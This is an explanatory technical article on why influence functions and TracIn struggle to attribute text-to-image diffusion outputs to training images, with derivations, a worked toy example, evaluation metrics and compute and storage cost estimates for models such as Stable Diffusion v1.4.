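# Training-data attribution for text-to-image diffusion models: why influence functions and TracIn struggle at scale

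## What attribution asks, and how influence functions and TracIn answer it

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output of a machine-learning model. In a text-to-image model, the output is an image generated from a written prompt, and the training examples are captioned images, sometimes hundreds of millions of them. Researchers call the generated image and its prompt together the query. An attribution method gives every training image a score for that query, and the images with the highest scores are the generated image's presumed sources.

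Most of the field defines the score counterfactually, by whether the model would still produce this image if certain training images had been absent. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of training images as influential if a model retrained from scratch without it can no longer reproduce the query. This definition does not depend on resemblance. A photograph may look very much like the query and still make no difference, because the model learned the same thing from many other photographs. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes visual similarity as an incomplete guide to how much one image shaped the model's behaviour on another.

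Artists and other contributors want attribution as a basis for payment, and *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) puts a value on data contributors for this purpose. For copyright disputes, *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) frames the question as whether removing certain works would have made an image substantially less likely. Engineers want attribution for cleaning data, since training sets scraped from the web contain too many outliers and wrong labels to curate by hand, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025).

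Finding the most influential set of K images directly from this definition would require retraining the model once for every possible such set, which is infeasible. Practical methods therefore score each image separately and take the K highest-scoring ones, which ignores interactions between images.

The definition also allows for the possibility that no training image had much influence on an output. WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, an August 2026 press release on research at MIT, reports that for models trained on large datasets the attribution question may often have no answer. MIT News' *Does generative AI actually copy artists?* adds that models can replicate an artist's style even when the training data omitted that artist's work. Where this holds, a faithful method would score every image near zero, but ranking the images by score would still produce a top ten.

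### The model and its loss

Many text-to-image systems are latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). A pretrained network, the autoencoder, compresses each image into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and can turn a latent back into pixels. The diffusion model works only on latents. Below, $x$ stands for the latent of an image, $c$ for its prompt, and $z=(x,c)$ for the pair.

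Training consists of spoiling images with noise and teaching a network to recognise the noise. For each image the training program picks a timestep $t$, a whole number between 1 and $T$ (typically 1,000), and an array $\epsilon$ of Gaussian noise of the same shape as $x$. It then mixes the two:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so a small timestep leaves the image almost intact and a large one leaves almost pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, receives the noisy latent, the timestep and the prompt, and returns a guess at the noise. Its loss on one image is the squared error of that guess, averaged over timesteps and noise:

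$$\ell(\theta,z)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Nobody computes this average exactly. A training step uses one noise draw per image, meaning one random choice of timestep and noise. Estimating an image's loss later, or the gradient of that loss, requires averaging over several draws, and some error remains. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which let the encoded words influence the noise prediction at every timestep. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step.

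Attribution methods can also compute this loss on the query, as if it were a training image, by adding noise to the generated image, having the model predict the noise, and recording the error. A low loss means that the model represents the image well. They therefore usually try to predict how the loss on the query would change if training images were removed.

The loss is still only a proxy. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider the probability of generating the query a more natural quantity to measure, but in diffusion models it is hard to compute and even harder to differentiate. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) object in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* that a change in the loss doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in the generated image, so a method can predict the loss correctly without showing whether the image would have been different.

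### Influence functions: the effect of removal

Retraining the model once per training image is infeasible, so influence functions estimate what retraining would have done. The technique comes from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning. It estimates how the trained parameters would begin to change if one example's weight in the training loss were reduced slightly, then extrapolates that change linearly to zero weight.

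Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $N$ training images $z_1,\dots,z_N$. Reduce the weight of one image $z_j$ by an amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell(\theta,z_n)-\varepsilon\,\ell(\theta,z_j)$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ this is the model as trained. At $\varepsilon=1/N$ the term for $z_j$ has vanished, and $\theta(1/N)$ is the model retrained without it.

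At a minimum the gradient is zero, and this holds for every value of $\varepsilon$. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^*,z_j),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^*,z_j)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It has one row and one column per parameter, so it is far too large to store for a model with close to a billion parameters. The vector on the right, $\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^*,z_j)$, is the per-image gradient, which contains the derivative of one image's loss with respect to each parameter.

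Multiplying by $1/N$ turns the rate of movement into an estimated shift of the parameters. Multiplying that shift by the gradient of the measured quantity $m$ at the query $\hat z$ turns it into an estimated change in $m$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_j,\hat z)=\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta m(\theta^*,\hat z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^*,z_j)$$

If $m$ is the loss on the query, a positive value means the loss would rise without $z_j$, so the image helped the model to produce the query. The sign convention differs between papers. Koh and Liang wrote the formula for adding weight to an example, which puts a minus sign in front, while Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it for removal, as here. Many papers also drop the factor $1/N$, which doesn't change the ranking. The estimate for a group of images is the sum of the estimates for each image.

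Comparing the two gradients shows whether training on the image and training on the query would move the parameters in similar directions. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set. For a gradient of a given size, removing an image moves the parameters less in directions where doing so would sharply raise the loss on the other images than in directions where that loss would barely change.

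Koh and Liang tested the effect of leaving out this correction on a logistic regression classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7. Many of them actually lowered the model's predicted probability that the test image was a 7, because they differed greatly from it in the features the model used.

Influence functions give good estimates for models as simple as logistic regression. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on all ten handwritten digits and took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image. They then retrained the model without each of these images, one at a time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

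The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and curves upward in every direction, and that the parameters sit exactly at that minimum. Logistic regression comes close to meeting these assumptions, but a diffusion model does not. Sindlinger and colleagues, who test influence functions on language models, list the standing objections. The loss surfaces of neural networks are often flat or curve downward in some directions, so $H$ may have no usable inverse, and developers rarely train a network to convergence. The usual fixes make $H$ invertible but shift the estimate away from the effect of removing an example. Even the exact effect of removing one example is an awkward target, because it is highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining and can miss effects that examples have only as a group.

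### TracIn: contribution along the training path

TracIn avoids both the Hessian and the assumption of a minimum by measuring something else. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, treat training as a ledger. Suppose each training step $k$ uses one example $z_k$ and moves the parameters from $\theta_k$ to $\theta_{k+1}$. Whatever the step does to the loss on the query goes to the account of the example that the step used:

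$$\text{TracIn}_{\text{ideal}}(z,\hat z)=\sum_{k:\,z_k=z}\left[\ell(\theta_k,\hat z)-\ell(\theta_{k+1},\hat z)\right]$$

The ideal scores, summed over all training examples, equal the total decrease in the query's loss from the start to the end of training.

The ideal form is of no use for a generated image, because one would need the query while training is still running, and the image comes into existence only afterwards. Real training also processes examples in batches, and there is no obvious way to divide a batch's effect among its members. A first-order approximation deals with the batches. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta_k$, the step is $\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k=-\eta_k\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_k,z)$, and for small steps the fall in the query's loss is about

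$$\eta_k\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_k,\hat z)\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_k,z)$$

In a batch of $b$ examples, each example gets its own dot product divided by $b$. Garima and colleagues checked the approximation on a small digit classifier and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes per step.

Saved checkpoints, copies of the parameters stored during training, take care of the missing query. The practical score replaces the full history with $C$ of them:

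$$\text{TracInCP}(z,\hat z)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}\eta_i\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_i,z)\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_i,\hat z)$$

TracIn's sum over checkpoints approximates the true training history if, between checkpoints, training visits each example exactly once and keeps the learning rate constant. When only a few checkpoints are available, the sum omits much of that history, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) identifies this as a likely source of error. For a diffusion model, each gradient in the sum is also an average over noise draws.

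With a single checkpoint at the end of training, the TracIn score is the influence function with $H$ replaced by the identity matrix, apart from a constant factor. Sindlinger and colleagues use this curvature-free version, which they call GradSim, as one of their three methods. Despite their similar formulas, TracIn and influence functions estimate different things. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains, removal-based methods define influence through changes to the training set, whereas TracIn holds the training set fixed and tracks how the parameters change during training. Its score measures an image's contribution during one training run and does not predict the result of training without that image.

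Garima and colleagues consider theirs the better question when a training set contains copies. Deleting one of two near-identical photographs hardly changes the model, because the other remains, even though the pair may have mattered a lot. If payment were based on the effect of removal, each photographer would be owed little or nothing. TracIn would credit both, which seems to be an advantage for deciding payment. But it does not measure the effect of removal, so it cannot show whether the model would have worked as well without a particular photograph.

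### A model with one parameter

A small example shows how much the quantities can differ. Suppose we fit a single number $\theta$ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 6, using half the squared error, $\ell(\theta,x)=\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, as the loss. The best fit is the mean, $\theta^*=3$. The gradient for a data point $x$ is $\theta-x$, and the Hessian is 1. The query is 5, and its loss at $\theta^*$ is $\tfrac12(3-5)^2=2$.

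Removing the 6 leaves 1, 2 and 3, whose mean is 2. The true shift is therefore −1, and the loss on the query rises by 2.5, from 2 to 4.5.

The influence function estimates the change in the query's loss without refitting. The gradient for the 6 is $3-6=-3$. The Hessian is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing, and multiplying by $1/N=1/4$ gives an estimated parameter shift of −0.75. The query's gradient is $3-5=-2$, so the estimated change in its loss is $(-2)\times(-0.75)=1.5$.

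The estimate falls short by 1, and two errors contribute 0.5 each. First, removing the 6 also removes a quarter of the training loss's curvature, but the formula still uses the full Hessian, so it gives a shift of 0.75 instead of 1. Second, the formula approximates the query's curved loss with a straight line. With a thousand data points instead of four, the error in the shift would be 0.1%. Liu and colleagues, working with diffusion models, omit the corresponding correction from their score because they found it negligible for the ranking.

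For TracIn, take a learning rate of 0.1 and two checkpoints, one at the starting value $\theta=0$ and one at $\theta=3$. At 0 the gradients for the 6 and for the query are −6 and −5, with product 30. At 3 they are −3 and −2, with product 6. The score is $0.1\times(30+6)=3.6$. This does not overshoot the true value of 2.5, because it is not an estimate of it. The same arithmetic for all four data points gives:

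| Data point | True change in query loss if removed | Influence estimate | TracIn score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.11 | −1.00 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.61 | −0.50 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 3.6 |

Removing the 3 leaves the mean of the remaining numbers at 3, so by the removal standard it has no influence. TracIn gives it a positive score because it helped pull the parameter up from 0 towards the query early in training. The 1 and the 2 have opposite signs under the two methods. The fit to the query would improve without them, but they too pulled the parameter in the right direction from its start at 0. All of this disagreement comes from the checkpoint at 0. At $\theta=3$ alone, the TracIn scores would be −0.4, −0.2, 0 and 0.6, exactly proportional to the influence estimates, because the Hessian here equals 1. In a real network the Hessian does not equal 1, and both the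 curvature and the choice of checkpoints can change the ranking of the training examples.

### Two tests that later figures rely on

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS). An evaluator draws random subsets of the training set, for instance half the images each time, retrains the model on each subset and records the measured quantity for the query. The attribution method predicts the change in that quantity by adding up the scores of the images left out. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded values, averaged over queries. A score of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. Some papers multiply the score by 100.

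The LDS compares ranks, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. In the example above, the influence estimates and the TracIn scores both reach an LDS of 1 over the four subsets that leave out one number, although one of them misses the largest effect by 40 per cent and the other measures something else. A correct ranking may be enough to find the most likely sources of an image, but payments in proportion to influence would also require accurate sizes.

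Leave-K-out retraining tests only the images that a method ranks highest for a query. The evaluator deletes the top K, retrains the model from scratch, and checks how much worse the new model reproduces the query. Every combination of query and method therefore requires a full training run. Wang and colleagues measure the decline in reproduction by how much the noise-prediction loss on the query rises and by how much the generated image changes when the new model starts from the same noise and prompt.

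Comparing pictures this way makes sense because earlier work found that two diffusion models trained independently on the same data turn the same starting noise into nearly the same image, so a large difference points to the missing data. Higher numbers are better on both measures, but they depend on K and the size of the training set, so one can compare methods only when K and the training set size are the same. In the four-number example with K equal to 1, both methods would delete the 6 and get the same result, a rise of 2.5.

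## What a full-scale run would cost

Influence functions and TracIn both need the gradient of the loss for each of the $N$ training images, averaged over $M$ noise draws. The number of model parameters, $P$, determines the length of each gradient and much of the work of computing it. TracIn repeats the whole computation at $C$ checkpoints, while an influence function uses only the final model. The compute needed for the gradients scales with $P \times N \times M$ for influence functions and $P \times N \times M \times C$ for TracIn.

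The computing time is therefore $N\times M\times C$ times that of one forward and backward pass, which itself rises with $P$. Storage grows as $P\times N\times C$ if the program averages the noise draws before saving, and as $P\times N\times C\times M$ if it must save them separately. The Hessian adds $P^2$ entries, regardless of the number of images.

### Why training leaves no per-image gradients behind

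The developer has already run backward passes over the whole training set, so the per-image gradients might seem to exist as a by-product. They don't, because a training program differentiates the average loss of a batch. Take a linear layer of the network. Let $a_i$ be the layer's input for image $i$, and $b_i$ the derivative of that image's loss with respect to the layer's output. The image's gradient for this layer is the matrix $b_ia_i^\top$, but training needs only the sum over the batch:

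$$\sum_i b_i a_i^\top = B^\top A$$

The rows of $A$ and $B$ are the individual $a_i$ and $b_i$. The GPU computes the right-hand side as a single matrix product without forming the separate terms, which is a large part of why batched training is fast.

Keeping each image's gradient separate would multiply the memory for gradients by the batch size. With 860 million parameters at two bytes each, a batch of 512 images would need about 880 GB, and an Nvidia H100, the GPU used for most of the timings below, has 80 GB. Processing the images one at a time avoids the memory problem but leaves much of the GPU idle. Gradients saved during training would also be poorly suited to an influence function, since each comes from a single noise draw and from parameters that have changed since. Liu and colleagues list reusing gradients from pre-training as future work.

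### Why a diffusion model needs many passes per image

For an image classifier with fixed parameters, one forward and backward pass gives the exact gradient of the loss on a given image and label. A diffusion model's loss is an average over noise draws, and the gradient can differ greatly between a small timestep, where the network removes fine-grained noise, and a large one, where it estimates the layout.

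Training can use one random draw of timestep and noise per image at each step because the errors average out over millions of steps. Attribution ranks images by score, so the error from an unlucky draw can move an image up or down the ranking. Averaging over independent draws reduces this error only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many passes.

Researchers use only a small fraction of the thousand or so timesteps. *DMin* (Lin, Lao and Zhao, 2024) uses 5 or 10 per image. Liu and colleagues use 32 for their own method and 50 or 100 for DAS, an earlier gradient method they ran for comparison. The calculations below assume 50.

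### Storage for Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used open latent diffusion model, has a denoising network with about 860 million parameters. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, can serve as the corpus to search.

One gradient takes 1.7 GB at half precision (two bytes per number). Storing gradients for all 400 million images would take about 690 petabytes, or 690 million GB, even if each image's gradients were averaged over noise draws into one. TracIn with five checkpoints would need five times as much, about 3,400 petabytes.

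The Hessian has 860 million rows and as many columns. Storing it at single precision, with four bytes per entry, would take about 3 exabytes. Inverting a dense matrix takes on the order of $P^3$ operations, or about $6\times10^{26}$ here. A processor performing $10^{15}$ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100 at half precision, would need about 20,000 years. More hardware could in principle compute the gradients, but computing the exact inverse Hessian is infeasible, so every influence function for a model of this size relies on an approximation.

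Lin and colleagues had the same problem with a much smaller corpus. They fine-tuned all 2 billion parameters of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 9,288 images and calculated that storing uncompressed full-precision gradients at five timesteps would take 37.42 GB per image, or 339 terabytes in total. Keeping all 1,000 timesteps would take more than 7,450 GB per image. They left Hessian-based methods out of their comparison for this model because those methods needed hundreds of terabytes of cache and an inverse that was impractical even to approximate.

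Storing gradients in the same way for 400 million images would take about 15 exabytes, more than twenty times the figure for Stable Diffusion v1.4, because the model is a little over twice as large, the numbers have twice the precision, and the five timesteps are stored separately. The timesteps stay separate because the score of Lin and colleagues multiplies training and query gradients at each timestep and then adds up the products. An ordinary influence function can average a training image's gradients across timesteps before saving them.

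### Computing time

Liu and colleagues timed DAS on a model with roughly 100 million parameters, trained on the 118,287 captioned photographs of the MS-COCO dataset at 64×64 pixels. On one H100, each image took 23.2 milliseconds per timestep, so the whole set took 38.1 hours with 50 timesteps.

At the same rate, 400 million images would take $4\times10^8\times50\times0.0232$ seconds, or about 15 years on one GPU. TracIn with five checkpoints would take about 74 years.

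The DAS rate is somewhat too high because it includes an extra forward pass and the compression of each gradient by random projection. The curvature pass of Liu and colleagues' method, which needs no separate gradient for each image, covered the same photographs and timesteps in 10.0 hours, or about 6 milliseconds per evaluation. But both rates are much too low for Stable Diffusion v1.4, which has more than eight times as many parameters as the model they were measured on. If compute time rises in proportion to parameters, the faster rate gives about 33 GPU-years and the slower one about 126, so 15 GPU-years is a reasonable lower bound.

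Each evaluation also takes longer with larger images. Liu and colleagues measured 13.0 milliseconds per evaluation on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images without captions. Scaling that measurement by the number of images and timesteps predicts 21.4 hours for MS-COCO, little more than half the actual time. They attribute the difference to MS-COCO's larger images and text input.

The timing from Lin and colleagues suggests that a big model may need far more GPU time than the floor. Computing and caching the gradients of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium took 330 GPU-hours on older Nvidia A100s, for 9,288 images at five timesteps. That is about 26 seconds per image and timestep, some 1,100 times as long as for the 100-million-parameter model. The number of parameters accounts for a factor of about 20, and the older GPU and larger pictures for some of the rest. Much of the remainder was presumably spent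 normalising, shuffling and compressing the gradients, each a vector of 2 billion numbers. At this rate, 400 million images would take about 1,600 GPU-years with only five timesteps. A better implementation could surely be faster, but an estimate scaled up from a small model's time clearly omits some of the work a large model requires.

### The same sum for a current open model

Few developers publish enough to repeat the calculation for a recent system. One exception is *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a text-to-image model with 3 billion parameters and 162.9 million training images, all from public datasets. The model, also called i1, uses flow matching, which is closely related to noise prediction and also draws a random noise level for each image. One half-precision gradient takes 6 GB, so storing one for every training image would take about 980 petabytes. The corpus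 is less than half the size of LAION-400M, but the total is higher because the model is larger.

Zeng and colleagues also report their training times, so we can compare attribution with training. The main stage, at 256×256 pixels, ran for 2 million steps with 512 images each, or about 1.02 billion image evaluations. It took 383 hours on a TPU v5p-128, a machine built from Google's AI processors. Attribution with fifty draws for each of the 162.9 million images would take 8.1 billion evaluations, about eight times as many as the main training stage. At the speed of training, the same machine would need about 3,000 hours, or 127 days. Attribution would be slower than that, because it can't add up the gradients within a batch as training does.

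The ratio depends on how often training uses each image. The main stage of i1 used each one about six times on average, though it used images in its smaller datasets far more often. The MS-COCO model of Liu and colleagues trained on each photograph about 325 times, so 50 draws per photograph amount to 15 per cent of the evaluations in the training run. Gradient-based attribution therefore looks like a modest addition to training on a small benchmark, but on a web-scale corpus, where most images are used only a few times, it can take several times as much compute as training did.

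In the last stage of i1's training, at 1024×1024 pixels, the same machine processed about 71 images a second, compared with about 740 at 256×256. Attributing a 1024×1024 image at its original resolution would therefore take about ten times as long per evaluation.

*LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 6 billion parameters, twice as many as i1, and about 220 million training samples. The last column of the table applies the 23.2 milliseconds to every model, so it shows only the effect of corpus size and understates the time for the three larger models.

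| Model and corpus | Parameters | Images | One gradient | All gradients | Dense Hessian | GPU time at 23.2 ms, 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO test model | about 100 million | 118,287 | 0.2 GB | 24 TB | 40 PB | 38 hours |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, LAION-400M | 860 million | 400 million | 1.7 GB | 690 PB | 3 EB | 15 years |
| i1 | 3 billion | 162.9 million | 6 GB | 980 PB | 36 EB | 6 years |
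| LLaDA-Image | 6 billion | 220 million | 12 GB | 2,600 PB | 144 EB | 8 years |

The gradients of the test model would fit on a few hard disks. This is one reason methods that work in published experiments can fail on commercial systems.

### Store the gradients or recompute them

The training images stay the same from one query to the next, so their gradients can be computed once and stored. A new query then needs only its own gradient, one multiplication by the inverse Hessian if the method uses one, and a dot product with every stored gradient. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, the stored gradients would take up 690 petabytes, and each query would have to read all of them. At 100 GB a second, one full read would take 80 days. The gradients are also specific to one set of parameters, so a new version of the model would make them obsolete.

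The alternative is to recompute the gradients for every query instead of storing them. For each training image, the program computes the gradient, multiplies it by the query's gradient, records the score and discards the image's gradient. This removes the storage problem, but every query then requires a full pass over the training set, which takes at least 15 GPU-years.

Several queries can share a sweep. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute queries in batches, so that each training gradient, once computed, serves all of them. If $Q$ queries share the sweep and one forward and backward pass costs $c$, the gradients cost each query

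$$\frac{NM}{Q}\,c+M\,c$$

The second term covers the query's own gradient and is tiny. Sharing one sweep among a thousand queries reduces the 15 GPU-years to about five GPU-days per query. However, the query gradients have to stay in memory throughout the sweep, and an 80 GB GPU could hold at most 46 of them for Stable Diffusion v1.4, with no room left for the model. Users would also have to wait for enough queries to come in and for the sweep to finish.

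Some scoring formulas make it impractical to cache the training gradients. Liu and colleagues compare a training image and a query under the same noise, square the result, and then average over the noise draws. Averaging the training gradients first would give a different score, so a cache would have to store the gradients for each draw separately. For the 50,000 tiny images of CIFAR-10 at 32 draws, this would take on the order of a petabyte, even if the cache held only the vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$ from which the gradients can be rebuilt. Their method therefore stores only its curvature matrices, about 2.4 GB, and recomputes the training gradients on every pass.

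### Against the price of an image

Text-to-image platforms typically charge 5 to 10 cents per image, according to *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025). They conclude that attributing an image with existing methods can cost orders of magnitude more than the image earns. Their own slow but accurate method, which runs only forward passes over the corpus, took two hours per query on just 100,000 images.

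Suppose that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. Ten cents, the price of the image, then buys three minutes, enough to compute gradients for about 155 training images at 50 draws each. A sweep of 15 GPU-years costs about $260,000. If sharing sweeps were the only saving, about 2.6 million queries would have to share each one to bring the gradient cost down to ten cents per query, and the platform would still spend the entire price of the image on attribution.

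Even sharing a sweep would not be enough, because it doesn't reduce the number of dot products. Each query still needs 400 million of them between vectors of 860 million numbers, or about $7\times10^{17}$ operations. At an H100's peak speed, these take more than 11 minutes and cost about 38 cents. This final comparison alone costs several times what the customer paid, so a service that attributes every image has to use vectors much shorter than the full gradients.

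For a single investigation, a thousand GPUs could complete the 15 GPU-years in less than a week, and a party to a large copyright case might pay $260,000, or several times that, to trace one disputed image. That price covers the gradients but not the inverse Hessian, so it would buy a TracIn score at one checkpoint, or an influence estimate using an approximation of the curvature that takes little compute.

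### What outsiders lack

All these calculations assume access to the training data, which the people with most reason to ask for an attribution, such as artists and their lawyers, often don't have. Zeng and colleagues observe that developers of leading models often don't release the training data or full recipe, even when they publish the weights, and that the sources and size of the dataset are unknown for most of these models. An outsider can download the published weights and compute the query's gradient, but has no gradients from training examples to compare it with.

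The images alone would not be enough either, because the gradient also depends on the caption. For i1, Zeng and colleagues had another AI model write the captions, with up to five per image in some of the datasets. Someone who paired the same images with the text found beside them on the web would compute gradients for examples the model never saw.

TracIn also needs checkpoints saved during training. Chen and colleagues release four checkpoints of LLaDA-Image, but all four are finished models: a standard version, a faster one, and a lower-precision copy of each. They don't show how the parameters changed over the training run. Many developers also train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter using running averages of past gradients. Reproducing the original training steps would require those averages too, but developers have little reason to release them because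 they are of little use to anyone who only wants to generate images.

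## Choosing what to differentiate and which noise levels to use

The influence-function formula works for any measured quantity, so whoever runs the attribution must choose one. The choice adds little compute, because most candidate quantities need the same forward and backward passes, but it strongly affects which images rank highest.

### The probability of the image

The most natural choice is the logarithm of the probability that the model generates the query. A diffusion model reaches an image through a chain of $T$ denoising steps, and many different chains can end in the same image, so its probability is an integral over all of them:

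$$p_\theta(x_0)=\int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

With 1,000 steps and the latents of Stable Diffusion v1.4, the integral runs over about 16 million variables. An exact calculation exists for samplers that add no random noise between steps. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that it makes sense only if the training data have a continuous density, which ordinary pixel values don't, and that it gives the model's probability only for that kind of sampling. An influence function would also need the derivative of the result with respect to every parameter, which is hard to obtain.

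Even the exact log-probability might not help much. In the same experiments, once the training set was large enough, the log-probability of a generated image stayed almost constant whichever half of the training images the researchers removed, so a ranking based on it would depend on differences close to zero.

### Quantities built from the denoising error

The usual substitute is the training loss on the query, $\ell(\theta,\hat z)$. It is closely related to the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that can never exceed the log-probability and is much easier to compute. Apart from terms that don't depend on the parameters, the negative of the bound is the same denoising error with a different weight on each timestep:

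$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\frac{\beta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise added at step $t$, $\alpha_t=1-\beta_t$, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the randomness in the corresponding generation step. On a common schedule, $\beta_t$ rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. With this schedule and $\sigma_t^2=\beta_t$, the cleanest timestep has about 50 times the weight of the noisiest, while the training loss weights all timesteps equally.

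If someone saved every intermediate latent when generating the image, the probability of that one chain is available too:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{0:T})=\log p(x_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$$

Each term is a Gaussian log-density, which is easy to compute. The company running the model could keep these latents, but an artist who finds the picture online would not have them.

A further option is to attribute a single step of the generation. At step $t$ the sampler holds a half-denoised latent $x_t$, from which the model can jump straight to an estimate $\hat x_0^{t}$ of the finished image, roughly the average of all the images it could still produce. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, add noise to this estimate at level $t$ and measure the denoising error over $k$ draws:

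$$f_t=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\lVert\epsilon_i-\epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x_0^{t}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_i,\;t\right)\right\rVert^2$$

Later papers call the method Journey-TRAK. Its rationale is that a feature of the picture tends to form within a few steps. In one example, the chance that the sampler would produce a horse rose steeply between steps 650 and 500. Training images of horses began to appear among the most helpful at around step 575, and after step 500 they also appeared among the most harmful. By then the picture was certain to be a horse, so the remaining influence presumably concerned details such as its colour. The same training image can help early in the generation and hinder later, and averaging over timesteps hides this change.

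Georgiev and colleagues checked the scores for step 400 by removing the top-ranked images, retraining, and using the retrained model only for steps 400 to 300. This changed the distribution of possible outputs more than removing the images most similar to the query did. The method works less well for finished images. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested it on a small benchmark of two CIFAR-10 classes in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, and measured an LDS (multiplied by 100) of 12.2 for this method and 15.9 for the ordinary loss. They had expected the lower score because the method was designed for half-denoised images.

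### The D-TRAK puzzle

If the aim is to predict how the loss will change, the gradient of the loss should be the right one to use. Zheng and colleagues found by accident that other gradients predict it better. They were working with TRAK, which is an influence function computed on gradients shortened by random projection, with the curvature estimated from those same gradients. Their variant, D-TRAK, replaces the loss with another function throughout: for the query, the training images and the curvature. The function that they settled on is the squared size of the predicted noise:

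$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

The true noise $\epsilon$ no longer appears as a target, so this function contains no information about whether the prediction is any good. The researchers still tested every variant on how well it ranked the changes in the actual training loss after retraining. These are the LDS values, multiplied by 100, for generated images on the two-class benchmark:

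| Function differentiated | 10 timesteps | 100 timesteps | 1,000 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 5.1 | 12.1 | 15.5 |
| ELBO | 3.5 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Squared norm of the output | 16.2 | 22.6 | 23.9 |
| Average of the output | 16.8 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Largest entry of the output | 4.0 | 8.1 | 15.9 |

The squared norm with 10 timesteps beat the correct loss with 1,000 timesteps. The average of the predicted noise did nearly as well, though it has no obvious meaning. The advantage also held for a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on paintings in two styles, where the LDS at 10 timesteps was 24.2 for D-TRAK and 7.8 for TRAK. The gap narrowed at 100 timesteps, where D-TRAK's LDS was 26.5 and TRAK's was 20.0.

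The two gradients differ less than one might expect:

$$\nabla_\theta\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2=2(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)^\top\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta,\qquad\nabla_\theta\lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2=2\,\epsilon_\theta^\top\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta$$

The gradients of the loss and the squared norm both multiply the same matrix, the derivative of the network's output, by a vector. That vector is the prediction error for the loss and the prediction itself for the squared norm. Zheng and colleagues also tried vectors in between, $\eta\,\epsilon_\theta-(1-\eta)\,\epsilon$, with $\eta$ running from 0 to 1. At $\eta=0.5$, which gives the gradient of the loss up to a constant, the results were the worst in the range. Accuracy rose as $\eta$ moved away from 0.5 in either direction, even towards $\eta=0$, where the vector contains only random noise and not the model's prediction.

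This pattern suggests that the prediction error is a poor vector to multiply by. In a well-trained model, the predicted noise nearly equals the true noise, and the difference is small and erratic. Zheng and colleagues similarly propose that the other functions preserve more of the information in the derivative of the output, but they say they have no satisfactory theory.

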